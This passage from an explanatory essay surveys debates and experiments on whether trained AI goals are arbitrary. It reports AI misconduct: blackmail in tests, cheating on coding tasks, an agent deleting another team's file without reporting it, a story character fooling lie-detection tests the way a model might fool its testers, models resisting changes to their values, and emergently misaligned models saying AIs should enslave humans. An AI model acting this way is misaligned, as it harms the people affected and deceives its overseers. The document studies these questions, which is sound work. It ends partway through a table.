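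Another participant brought up a video game experiment by Langosco and colleagues. An AI learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the AI ran to the right-hand end anyway. This looks like an example of the red barn problem, but putting the coin somewhere else in just a couple of percent of training episodes fixed it. The AI learned to go for the coin, even though astronomically many strange strategies would also have fitted the new mixture of examples.

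This is the most encouraging evidence in the exchange, because it shows that a little well-chosen training can make the intended goal far more likely than the alternatives. But much depends on choosing the right examples. The experimenters could do this because they could see that the AI was ignoring the coin, and they knew how to move the coin. Nobody knows how to vary human flourishing in the same way, or how to test what an AI would do with the power to take over the world without giving it that power.

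### Legs and creationists

Even the claim that few goals are good depends on how you count them. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a 2026 post, illustrates this with a puzzle named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. A triangle with three equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the edge. If someone draws a straight line across the circle at random, what is the chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle?

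- If we choose the line's two endpoints at random on the edge of the circle, the answer is 1/3.
- If we choose a radius, pick a random point on it and draw the line at right angles through that point, the answer is 1/2.
- If we pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the line, the answer is 1/4.

All three methods treat every option equally, but they define the options differently, so we need to know how somebody actually draws the line. Likewise, a list of possible goals is only one way of describing possible AIs, and it may poorly reflect how training produces them.

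A commenter replied that this didn't help much, because good goals would be rare by almost any method of counting unless somebody deliberately chose a method that favoured them. The post's author answered with an example about legs. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Most would produce something like a blob of brain. Yet legs are very common among clever animals, because natural selection favours them.

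Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments about AI to a creationist argument that leaves out selection. Creationists calculate that a working protein could hardly ever form by chance and conclude that God must have made it.

Selection can find rare things when they are useful. Legs help an animal get around, and something that only looked like a leg would be no use. But an AI that only acted as though it cared about people might do just as well in training as one that really did. So the example of legs shows that good goals needn't be unlikely just because they are rare, but it gives no reason to expect them.

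The two sides in that discussion ended up closer than they sounded. The author agreed that counting provides some evidence, though less the further it gets from how developers really train AIs, and the commenter accepted that nearly all the work is in finding out how the details of training change the odds.

### Would selection wear away a silly goal?

Selection also continues after training if AIs compete with one another. The orthogonality thesis does not cover this selection, because it is about which minds could exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for moving from that modest claim to the much stronger one that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation.

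In April 2026, a writer called lumpenspace developed the complaint into a theory in the essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. Lumpenspace concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it, but doubts that a goal like paperclips would survive in minds that improve themselves and compete. "Paperclip" is a human concept, so a machine whose understanding of physics kept changing would have to keep working out what counted as one, while its rivals could pursue greater capability directly. On this view, minds that valued intelligence for its own sake would win in the long run. The theory draws heavily on the British philosopher Nick Land, who held that drives such as self-preservation and the pursuit of resources are more than tools for reaching other goals, because selection turns agents into embodiments of those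 drives.

In lumpenspace's main example, the human urge to explore the next valley grew into a desire to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang. If intelligence can transform a motive that much, we shouldn't expect a superintelligence to keep a crude one unchanged.

How much this matters depends on how long the competition lasts. Suppose caring about paperclips makes a machine's resources grow more slowly than its rival's, by a tenth of a percentage point a year. If they start out equal, the rival will be only 1% larger after ten years but about 22,000 times larger after 10,000 years. A handicap this small is fatal only in a very long contest, so an AI that defeats all the others within a decade can probably keep its silly goal.

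lumpenspace calls this the strongest objection, and answers that even an unopposed ruler would have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for new threats. That is true, but it shows only that the ruler would need to stay intelligent. As with curiosity, needing intelligence is different from wanting it for its own sake. One commenter also doubted that intelligence always wins, because ants do extremely well, and swarms of simple, fast-copying programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones. lumpenspace replied that ants are not competing with us to rule anything.

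Some defenders of the orthogonality thesis thought the essay had misunderstood it. They took the thesis to be about what someone could design with a full understanding of intelligence, and considered it obvious that competition favours some goals over others. If that is all the thesis means, both sides can be right, but nobody can use it to predict what an AI will want after years of competition.

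The theory isn't much comfort to humans, and lumpenspace told a commenter that the essay doesn't claim peaceful coexistence is likely. A process that favoured minds devoted to intelligence would favour neither paperclips nor happy, free people. It might produce a less monotonous successor, since there is a great deal to discover, but a cosmopolitan would still want to know whether anyone enjoyed the discoveries.

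### Would our own descendants fail the test?

Hanson thought the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proved far too much. In his summary, the book says we can't predict from a mind's evolution or training what it will want in new circumstances, and that most things it could want would lead it to kill us. The book also says that joyful minds are rare, so a future that AIs control would be worth very little.

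But human descendants will also change through selection and learning. Hanson imagines dividing these descendants into a small group, "us", and a much larger one, "them". We can't predict what the larger group will eventually want, so by the same reasoning we should expect it to kill the smaller one. And since neither group would still be capable of joy by then, the killing wouldn't matter. Hanson finds this conclusion absurd and thinks the premises are wrong. He suspects that joy is common, that training tells us at least something about what a mind will want, and that people may have a long time to respond to how AIs behave and reward what they like.

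Some people had told him that AI is different because it will change faster, or because human desires are harder to reshape. He was not persuaded, because culture changes people quickly too, and he saw no reason to care about how many years pass rather than how much happens in them.

A reply in the comments, apparently from one of the book's authors, compares minds to engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't make a good engine. People who understand engines can still improve a car's design on purpose, but random changes to the blueprint will ruin the engine. In the same way, beings who enjoy life can deliberately create others who enjoy life, but they can't expect joy to turn up by chance.

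This explains how someone can believe that most possible minds are joyless without condemning all change. It doesn't fully answer Hanson, because nobody designed most of the changes in human values over the past thousand years. People campaigned to abolish slavery, but nobody planned the decline of duelling or the rise of romantic marriage. If unplanned change is enough to ruin a mind, we should worry about our great-grandchildren too.

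A better reply is that each generation of our descendants inherits human brains, with the same capacity for pain, boredom and affection, and changes only some of what its parents wanted. A few unplanned changes to a working mind are much less likely to be disastrous than a mind assembled at random. An AI's training begins with random numbers, so we would need some other reason to expect a familiar result. Our distant descendants also can't kill us, because they will be born after we die, whereas an AI could be built while we are alive.

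Other readers objected that Hanson had exaggerated, since Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that the details of a mind's wants are unpredictable. The response was that if developers can predict the broad features, they can choose ones they like. This is a strong point, because anyone who knew what our ancestors ate could have guessed that their descendants would love sweet, fatty food, even without predicting ice cream. But sucralose also fits the prediction that humans would like sweet things, and nobody could live on it. An AI with a broad liking for helping people might likewise be satisfied by something that only resembled help. So the dispute depends on how many of the details a good future needs, and in *Value is Fragile* Yudkowsky argues that it needs nearly all of them.

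### Stories without evidence

Barnett, who imagined the conscious paperclip makers, and his colleagues Erdil and Besiroglu make a more basic complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), an essay for the website of their company, Mechanize. They say the book's chapter with the main argument for expecting strange goals contains effectively no research on real systems. The chapter does contain a conversation of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company's AI. Nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is a story.

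Barnett and his colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker AIs, so that people can check it without anyone having to produce an unfriendly superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its goals, because its makers trained it until it acted friendly, and many possible goals could produce that behavior. Barnett and his colleagues compare this argument to suspecting a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The co-worker could be generous or could be plotting to poison everyone, and perhaps most of the possible motives are not generous. Barnett and his colleagues argue that nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

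The cookie example is a good parody of counting motives. We trust the co-worker because we know a lot about co-workers, however many motives somebody could imagine. But we have no such experience of superintelligent machines. The comparison would also be closer if the company had fired everyone who failed to bring cookies, because the cookies would then be much weaker evidence of generosity.

The book's supplement lists some evidence from real models, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok praising Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, so they are better evidence of human drives than of alien ones. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by a commenter with the initials S.K., answers their essay point by point. S.K. thinks that some behaviour is alien, such as the obsession with spirals that several models have shown,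 and that even if AIs did have human drives, making them safe might be no easier than it would have been to stop Germans from embracing Nazism. S.K. also argues that AIs that can't yet survive without people have nothing to gain by rebelling, so the absence of a rebellion is weak evidence that they wouldn't want one.

That last answer may be right, but it illustrates the complaint. If bad behaviour supports the theory and good behaviour doesn't count against it, no observation of a weak AI could refute it. lumpenspace, by contrast, ends by listing results that would count against the theory of selection, such as capable models keeping their exact training goals as their understanding of the world changes. Yudkowsky and Soares could make a similar list. The coin experiment shows that people can test whether a system has learned the intended goal or a substitute, and measure how much training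 it takes to correct the mistake.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the analogy with evolution that supports the ice cream example. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, adjusts all of its parameters directly. They think this is more like how a human brain learns. If you raise a child in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, the child will very probably grow up to think so too.

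A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum was not convinced that developers have such fine control. The reader argued that developers do change every parameter, but using a fairly simple score and a standard update rule, both of which could easily fit into DNA. Access to all the parameters helps only if someone knows what to change them to.

The lending example is also less reassuring than it looks. It shows that upbringing can reliably teach a child a moral rule, but the child already has a human brain and probably cares what the neighbours think. A nest builder who grew up in the same village might learn the rule just as well, obey it for years, and still care more about the stones than about the rule.

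## Stories in which humans are the strange minds

Readers of the nest story have to guess what it would be like to care about stones. In October 2025 Yudkowsky published *On Fleshling Safety*, a story of about 23,000 words in which machines have to guess at the puzzling goals of humans. He advises readers to treat it as nonfiction framed by a fictional dialogue. Its main characters, Klurl and Trapaucius, build space stations for a living. Their names echo those of the robot inventors in *The Cyberiad*, by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem.

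Billions of years ago, Trapaucius released a simple self-copying chemical into the Earth's ocean to see what would happen. When he last checked, 20,000 years ago, he found humans with bows and arrows. He tells this to Klurl as a funny story over drinks, and Klurl wants to leave for Earth at once.

### Two machines argue about humans

Klurl and Trapaucius first argue about what humans can do. Trapaucius thinks humans are harmless because they can't multiply 64-bit numbers, they think ten million times more slowly than machines, and each one dies before it could learn everything needed to make a nuclear weapon. Klurl answers that many humans could each learn part of the work, and could build devices to do the calculations. When the two arrive, they find thousands of nuclear missiles.

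Their longer argument is about what humans want. Machines design their children to be "korrigible", meaning that a child lets its maker correct its goals. Trapaucius has seen human children obey their parents. He considers himself humanity's ultimate parent because he started life on Earth, so he expects people to change their goals on request and give him their precious metals. At first he expects half the metal, but his estimate keeps rising as he talks.

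Klurl replies that children might instead obey their parents out of some odd mixture of "love", "imitation" and "respect", none of which would necessarily make them obey a stranger in a spaceship who wants iridium. Korrigibility seems simple to Trapaucius because his language has a short word for it. But the word stands for a great deal of code, and there is no particular reason evolution would have produced it.

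Trapaucius reasonably answers that evolution faced much the same problem as a machine parent, because children who ignore their elders walk off cliffs. Klurl agrees that this rules out many designs but thinks it leaves too many others. His example is foxes and rabbits. If foxes eat too many rabbits, both populations collapse, so an engineer would make foxes breed less when rabbits are scarce. Evolution usually doesn't, because a fox that holds back leaves fewer cubs than its neighbours. Klurl adds that when experimenters bred only from the slowest-growing groups of creatures, some became less fertile, but others ate their neighbours' young.

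He also quantifies the disagreement. Suppose evolution is ten times as likely to produce korrigibility as any single alternative. If there are 1,000 alternatives, the chance of korrigibility is 10/1,010, or about 1%. This is the same calculation as the nest builders', and it depends just as heavily on how strongly the process favours the hoped-for outcome.

In the comments, Yudkowsky said he was writing for people who think that training an AI gives it a reason to have the motives its trainers intend. Reversing the roles lets these readers judge that idea from their own experience, which they can't do for an AI. They know that loving their mothers doesn't make them want to send metal to whoever seeded the oceans.

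The machines then kidnap a woman named Karissa Sivar. They tell her to answer some questions truthfully and others falsely, so that they can learn to detect her lies, and then ask how to make humanity accept correction. She has read about safety tests on language models and worked out long ago what she would do in a model's place. When they order her to lie, she tenses her muscles and raises her voice, hoping they will think she does this whenever she lies. She then suggests that they leave all their knowledge behind and come back later. They take her advice, having designed a space station while they waited for her to speak, because each second of her speech feels like nearly four months to them.

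Humans use the gift to race towards superintelligence. Just before they succeed, a device inside a mountain explodes and destroys all life on Earth. Trapaucius had buried it billions of years earlier without knowing it. Every machine of his kind has hidden circuits that prevent rival superintelligences, because a being called Something once decided that a certain kind of conversation should go on forever. When Trapaucius returns for his metal and finds ash, he is mainly annoyed that he can no longer win the argument.

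### The case for Trapaucius

Several readers thought Trapaucius had better evidence than the story suggests for his repeated claim that the galaxy is safe and comfortable. Klurl treats the claim as wishful thinking, but the galaxy had long survived new minds, and there was a systematic reason, a buried device. The reader who pointed this out wasn't reassured about our own world, where nobody seems to have buried one. Our nearest equivalent might be people's habit of noticing dangers and trying to prevent them. Another reader called our record of doing so dismal and said we may be more at risk from pandemics now than in 2019.

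Real people might also be more obliging than Klurl expects. One reader thought that if an alien proved it had created us and asked for 10% of our iridium, we would give it some, and a few people would volunteer to have their values edited. The reader granted that Trapaucius might end up worse off than if humanity had never existed, but thought he would still be alive. On this view, if people aligned AI as well as Trapaucius accidentally aligned humans, they would probably do fairly well. This resembles Christiano's hope for a small share of kindness, and it also depends on whether a small share is enough to live on.

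Another complaint was that Klurl guesses too well. He has never met a human, yet his examples include love for parents, division of labour and nuclear weapons, all of which turn out to be real. His defenders answered that he offers these only as possibilities that Trapaucius shouldn't rule out. That is a fair reading of his words, but readers tend to trust the reasoning of a character who is repeatedly right, and Klurl is right because Yudkowsky already knew what humans are like.

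The best objection to the story starts from its exchange about gravity. Trapaucius protests that if many rules can fit the same observations, planets might be obeying some other law and ought to fly off into space. Klurl replies that planets follow an exact law and humans don't. One reader noted that Newton's law isn't exact either, but it is accurate enough to land a spacecraft on the Moon. Similarly, people who trust today's AIs to follow instructions may be claiming only that training has made the AIs reliable enough. AI companies also deliberately train for obedience, whereas Trapaucius seeded an ocean and left. The story is therefore a good warning against expecting a mind to share the wishes of someone who did almost nothing to shape it, but it is much weaker evidence about a mind that people have worked hard to shape.

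The reversal also changes whose side readers are on. Humanity is a failure by Trapaucius's standards, but few people would prefer a korrigible humanity that mined iridium for him. Most readers presumably want Karissa's lies to work, although an AI that fooled its testers in the same way would alarm them. Someone who welcomes AI successors could fairly conclude that a mind can disappoint its maker completely and still be worth having. But we approve of this disappointment because we share the humans' goals, and a Pebblesorter would likewise approve of a runaway AI that loved prime numbers.

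### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants, the weaker species, have somehow made humans serve their interests. The humans do what the ants themselves want, which may differ from what a kind human would think is good for ants. Conitzer describes seven versions of this arrangement through short memoirs by the humans who live under them.

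| Memoir | How the humans serve the ants | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They do jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. | A disease wipes out colonies, and the humans have no idea why. |
| 2 | They can do as they like, but they get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies so that they can kill more. |
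| 3 | They can study the world in their spare time but still do only the old jobs. | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it. |
| 4 | They can only give the ants information. | They can't explain infection to an ant. |
| 5 | They can act on what they learn, but only in ways that ants recognize. | They steer infected ants away from the colony but can't develop a medicine. |
| 6 | They can do anything that leaves the anthill and other sacred things unchanged. | They fill other planets with scientists who work to keep the ants on Earth safe. |
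| 7 | They try to work out what ants would want if ants understood everything humans do. | A council decides that ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. |

If the humans keep to actions that ants understand, they can't save the colonies, but with more freedom they do things that no ant could have thought to forbid. Conitzer contrasts this with the usual paperclip story, in which the disaster seems obvious in hindsight. The ants couldn't have foreseen an anteater farm, and nobody could explain one to them afterwards.

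The humans lose a great deal too. In the first memoir they never develop science, and they care more about killing an anteater than about dodging one another's spears. In the sixth they have plenty of science, but have spread across other planets for the sake of one species on one planet. The engineer in the seventh builds spaceships for ants and has no time to read the theories that justify the job. Nobody in any of the memoirs mentions a song or a child. Yet none of the narrators complains about serving ants, and the first remembers "good and busy days".

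Conitzer says he is arguing neither for nor against giving AI its freedom, and he warns that our special concern for humans may mislead us about the sixth memoir. But that memoir is uncomfortably like the paperclip story, with the goal of keeping ants safe instead of making paperclips. Devoting a galaxy of capable minds to one anthill seems wasteful, even though the goal came from living creatures. A cosmopolitan could feel the same about superintelligent machines that did nothing but protect human habits forever. Sutton's complaint about building slaves is somewhat persuasive here, though these servants appear to want the work.

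But the future in the sixth memoir is so narrow because ants shaped it, and as far as anyone knows, ants have no hopes for other species. Many humans do. Soares wants aliens to get whatever satisfies them, and he wants an AI to share that wish. An AI that served people like him would have to leave room for other minds, perhaps including its own.

Conitzer concludes that many approaches to alignment are inadequate if superintelligence means an AI that is to us as we are to ants. He suspects that researchers working on them often have a less extreme AI in mind, such as one that greatly outdoes us in some respects or imitates us well without much understanding. He isn't confident in the possible reply that we, unlike ants, could follow a superintelligence's reasons with enough help. He points out that people still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century.

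He calls the alignment of superintelligence "philosophy-complete", meaning that to do it very well, people might have to solve every problem in philosophy. For instance, if there are objective moral truths, it might be safer to let a superintelligence discover and act on them. But he also asks whether we would accept the result if the right thing were to let humanity die out and fill the universe with a particular kind of lizard. He doesn't recommend giving up. Computer scientists often find good enough answers to problems they can't solve efficiently in every case. Similarly, he says, people might settle for one of the more limited arrangements in the memoirs, as long as they admit what they would lose.

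### A human in the aliens' computer

Yudkowsky tried another reversal in episode #368 of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* (2023). He asked Fridman to imagine that extremely slow aliens had trapped him in a computer. Their society practises something like factory farming, and Fridman wants to stop it. Yudkowsky told him, grinning, to think of his plans as "world optimization" rather than world domination. In this scenario, Fridman is the fast, clever mind whose values differ from those of the aliens around him.

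In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith is more interested in whether Fridman would kill the aliens while escaping. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Fridman was presumably nice and wouldn't slaughter them, and Fridman eventually agreed. So a mind can be far more powerful than its captors, disagree with them about something important, and still have no wish to kill them. The example doesn't show how often this happens, because the mind in the box is human, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect AIs to be nice by default.

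One listener thought the aliens made the comparison unfair. Because a language model learns from human writing, the listener preferred to imagine a sped-up human genius in a world of slower humans. The listener doubted that such a person would try to kill everyone. The genius is a better comparison only if training on human writing produces something much like a human. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts that the less human-like an AI's motives are, the harder it is to make sure they stay safe in unfamiliar situations.

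Carlsmith's main concern, though, is how humans ought to behave. He points out that a paperclip maximizer looks a lot like a total utilitarian. Like the pleasure-maximizing machine in Bostrom's example, a utilitarian who counts only pleasure would ideally turn everything, including human bodies, into "hedonium", whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Some less strict theories allow killing only when enough is at stake, but a galaxy of pleasure could exceed almost any such threshold.

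Carlsmith thinks human ethics covers how to treat other agents as well as what to make out of the available matter. It includes norms against killing others or taking their things, and norms in favour of keeping agreements and helping others on their own terms when that requires little sacrifice. Without such norms, humans and paperclip maximizers would differ only in what they want to make. Carlsmith wants humans to live up to these norms well enough that aliens about to create us would have no reason to fear us as Yudkowsky fears paperclip maximizers. Christiano had made a similar appeal when he said that our situation and the AI's could have been reversed.

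### Neighbours who like paperclips

Carlsmith next imagines a group of humans who are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, and who spend their money on paperclips. They stack boxes of them in their gardens, and the richer members own warehouses. Like the example of a paperclip maximizer in an empty galaxy, this case separates the fear that AIs will kill us from the fear that they will waste the rest of the universe.

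By ordinary liberal standards, this is nobody else's business. We don't take over people's houses because they collect stamps or listen to noise music. These standards have limits, since nobody may torture a child, even in private, and Carlsmith adds that the same applies to a conscious digital mind. Carlsmith notes that when Yudkowsky wants people to feel the urge to intervene, he uses Babyeaters or factory farmers, who make others suffer. Carlsmith thinks that if Fridman woke up among peaceful paperclip makers who felt neither pain nor much happiness, he should mostly leave them alone and perhaps move to another planet.

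Suppose the paperclip lovers are cleverer and better organized than everyone else. They make the whole world richer and, without cheating or threatening anyone, gradually come to own most of it. Everyone else keeps their rights and has more than enough space, but nearly all the resources of the future go into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but it seems to him a very different kind of wrong from murder, and one that justifies different responses. You may kill five people who break into your house to kill you, if that is the only way to survive, but you may not run over five pedestrians who are blocking the road to the hospital. Likewise, people may fight off an AI that attacks them, but they may not treat an AI as an invader for peacefully competing with them for empty galaxies.

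### Does a neighbour have to be conscious?

One objection is that the paperclip lovers are human, whereas an AI could obey every law and feel nothing. It seems as odd to say that we owe tolerance to such an AI as to say that we owe it to a calculator.

Carlsmith is unusually willing to say that we might owe it something. He doubts that our present concept of consciousness is clear enough for so much of morality to depend on it. He imagines aliens who find that human brains lack some particular design and conclude that humans aren't "schmonscious". Trapaucius reasons in almost exactly this way when he says that humans can't suffer because they have no access to their own circuitry. Klurl asks what would follow if humans cared about their own unpleasant states as much as machines care about suffering.

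These examples are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that feelings are irrelevant. Trapaucius is wrong about us because we do suffer. If he had been right, and nobody on Earth felt anything, it would be much less clear what he owed us.

Carlsmith also argues that norms of cooperation exist partly to let agents with different goals live together, which doesn't require them to be conscious. Game theory applies to an unfeeling trading partner too, so people have a practical reason to keep a bargain with an AI. This is less obviously a reason to respect an AI that has nothing to offer and couldn't mind what happened to it. Carlsmith admits he is hand-waving about which agents qualify. His best guess is that it depends on how sophisticated they are, how much they act like agents, and whether they would have made good partners in other circumstances.

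### Respecting a mind without giving it everything

Carlsmith wants AIs that are moral patients and already share the world with us to have some influence over its future. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, an ideal in which a superintelligence does what humans would want if they knew more and thought better, to the extent that their wishes agree. Carlsmith asks why only humans should count. Excluding AIs because they aren't human would be the prejudice Page accused Musk of, and excluding them because their values differ from ours could justify excluding many people too.

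Influence comes in degrees, however. Carlsmith cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. People could give 1% of them, or 200 million galaxies, to conscious paperclip makers. That would be extraordinarily generous and still leave 99% for everyone else.

Equal treatment could give away far more than that without anyone choosing to. Suppose every conscious AI gets one vote and, starting from a million, they double in number each month by copying themselves. They would outnumber humanity in about 14 months. This would respect each AI as an individual, but it would also give them control of the future as surely as Carlsmith's paperclip lovers gain it. He accepts that property rights and democratic laws could survive in a world without love, joy, beauty or consciousness. To prevent that, he thinks, some of those in power have to care about such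 things and work to preserve them.

His essay doesn't settle how they could do so without wronging their neighbours. One possibility is to agree on limits to copying, or on each group's share of the galaxies, before anyone has a majority. Another, which Yudkowsky advised in 2008, is to avoid creating conscious AIs with different values until people are much better prepared. Carlsmith agrees but worries that people won't follow this advice.

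The distinction also holds with the roles reversed. If aliens created humans tomorrow, they would owe us our lives, a decent place to live, and perhaps some say in decisions that affected us. But they wouldn't owe us every star they could reach, and keeping most of those stars would hardly make them bigots.

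## Trained language models: are their values arbitrary?

The paperclip lovers and the nest builders want whatever their inventors chose. A language model's goals, if it has any, come from its training, so researchers can study them experimentally. Several groups have done so since 2025.

### From predicting text to acting as an assistant

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of mostly human writing. If a beggar knocks on a miser's door in a novel, a model that predicts the miser will hand over his coat will usually be wrong. To predict well, it has to learn how misers behave, and how saints and bullies do. But it can predict a character's behavior without sharing the character's values, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Pretraining alone therefore does not determine which of these characters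 the model will act like.

Later training narrows the choice. Developers show the model examples of a helpful assistant and reward the answers that people or other AIs rate highly. They also set it tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing code that passes tests, and adjust the network to make whatever earned a good mark more likely.

Training could give a language model human-like goals, such as helping people or getting revenge. It could also produce goals tied to the training signal, such as passing tests or pleasing raters. Or the goals could be arbitrary in the way the parables imagine, with no obvious connection to human wants or to anything the developers rewarded.

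Barnett mostly expects even a misaligned AI to have human-like goals. He thinks its preferences would be close to those in its training text, though not identical, because human ideas about what is valuable would shape what it wants. He admits that an AI could learn these ideas without sharing the preferences. His view is more plausible if later training mainly selects among characters the model already knows, because those would include a kind assistant but not a lover of tiny molecular squiggles. Pretraining would then make familiar goals much more likely to win the nest builders' lottery.

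Yudkowsky and Soares expect odd by-products, like the human taste for sucralose, that would show fully only once an AI was powerful enough to get what it wanted without people. Their prediction is hard to test on today's models because they and Barnett both expect a weak AI to behave well most of the time. They should disagree more about its failures. If Barnett is right, the failures should look like human failings or opinions, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares should expect at least some that don't resemble anything people want.

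### Choosing between 500 outcomes

Someone who answers every question at random has no values. To test whether language models do this, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models choices between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The list included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers also swapped the order of the options, so that a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

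They then tried to place all the outcomes on a single scale. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If x's utility is one unit higher than y's and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

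A model that prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano, and a piano to a parrot can't be placed on such a scale. Deciding by coin flip would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. When they could answer freely, for example about which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named their highest-ranked option in more than 60% of cases.

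Consistency is not reassuring by itself, since a paperclip maximizer would be perfectly consistent. What the models preferred matters more. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade one group's lives against another's, by fitting a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b.

Here N is the number of lives, while a and b depend on the group. The model values two numbers of lives equally when their utilities are equal. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

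The curve also implies that going from 1,000 lives to 2,000 counts for no more than going from one to two, because each doubling adds the same amount of utility. A ruler who thought like this would be terrifying. But people also often respond to large numbers of victims as if they were hardly worse than small ones, so the model could have picked up this weakness from human writing.

GPT-4o also discounted delayed payments as people tend to, along a hyperbolic curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens out. As models grew more capable, their preferences became more alike, even when different companies had built them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the reason.

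The rankings of nationalities are harder to classify. No developer would have chosen them, so they are by-products of training, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But valuing some nationalities above others is a familiar human prejudice, though this particular order is not a familiar one.

Larger models were also less willing to accept futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This faintly resembles how Biko's AI protects its goal of making heaps of 91. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this result doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values. They also changed some of a model's values by training it towards the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens. The model's political bias fell, including in situations the training had not covered.

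### Searching for a squiggle

People wrote all 500 outcomes, so the list could not reveal a passion for something nobody had thought of. Similarly, early humans choosing among berries, roots and antelope would have revealed a taste for sugar and fat, but not for ice cream.

A better test for squiggles would use a computer to search for the text a model most prefers. The search could start with random text, change one word, keep the change if the model preferred the result, and repeat this many thousands of times. Barnett should expect it to end with something recognizable, perhaps a description of a world at peace, while Yudkowsky and Soares should expect something closer to sucralose, or a string of symbols that means nothing to us.

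Even if the model's favourite were meaningless, that would not prove that the model had an alien goal. Researchers can find patterns of static that an image-recognition network confidently labels as an animal, and nobody concludes from this that the network has static as a goal. A strange favourite would be more worrying if the model also worked to obtain it, for instance by steering conversations towards it or accepting a lower score to see it again.

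In response to Barnett and his colleagues, S.K. mentioned language models' fascination with spirals. It is a possible example of an arbitrary value, because models seem to return to spirals unprompted. But spirals are also common in human mysticism, so models could easily have picked up the fascination from pretraining.

### Small lessons with large effects

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without warning the user. The examples did not mention ethics or politics. The researchers then asked the model a selection of open questions unrelated to code, and about 20% of its answers were misaligned. These answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans, dangerous advice and praise for Nazis. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

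The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't explain why the first model did. A natural explanation is that the first set of examples depicted someone who secretly harms people who trust them, and the model generalized to the rest of that character.

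This result suggests human-like goals, though not nice ones. A mind assembled from random drives would have no reason to connect faulty code with Hitler, but human stories contain many villains who have several vices at once. Barnett's prediction fits the experiment well, but human writing also includes many undesirable successors.

The same tendency might help people teach good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though advising someone about a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how Claude should act and why.

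Training directly on situations like those in the test worked less well, improving the test scores but not the results of separate audits. That model may have learned what this kind of test rewards, while the others may have learned something closer to a human-like idea of how a decent agent behaves. Developers can influence which of these a model learns, which is encouraging, but anyone who had looked only at the test scores could have mistaken one for the other.

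Researchers disagree about how widely such lessons usually generalize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits lasting several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

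On the other hand, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the finding by Chen and colleagues, because they picked failures that people already knew how to measure, while a company trying to give a model good character has to worry about situations that no benchmark covers.

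### Cheating at work

If training leaves models with a desire for high marks, that desire should show when cheating is the easiest way to get them. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes its design as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

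| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
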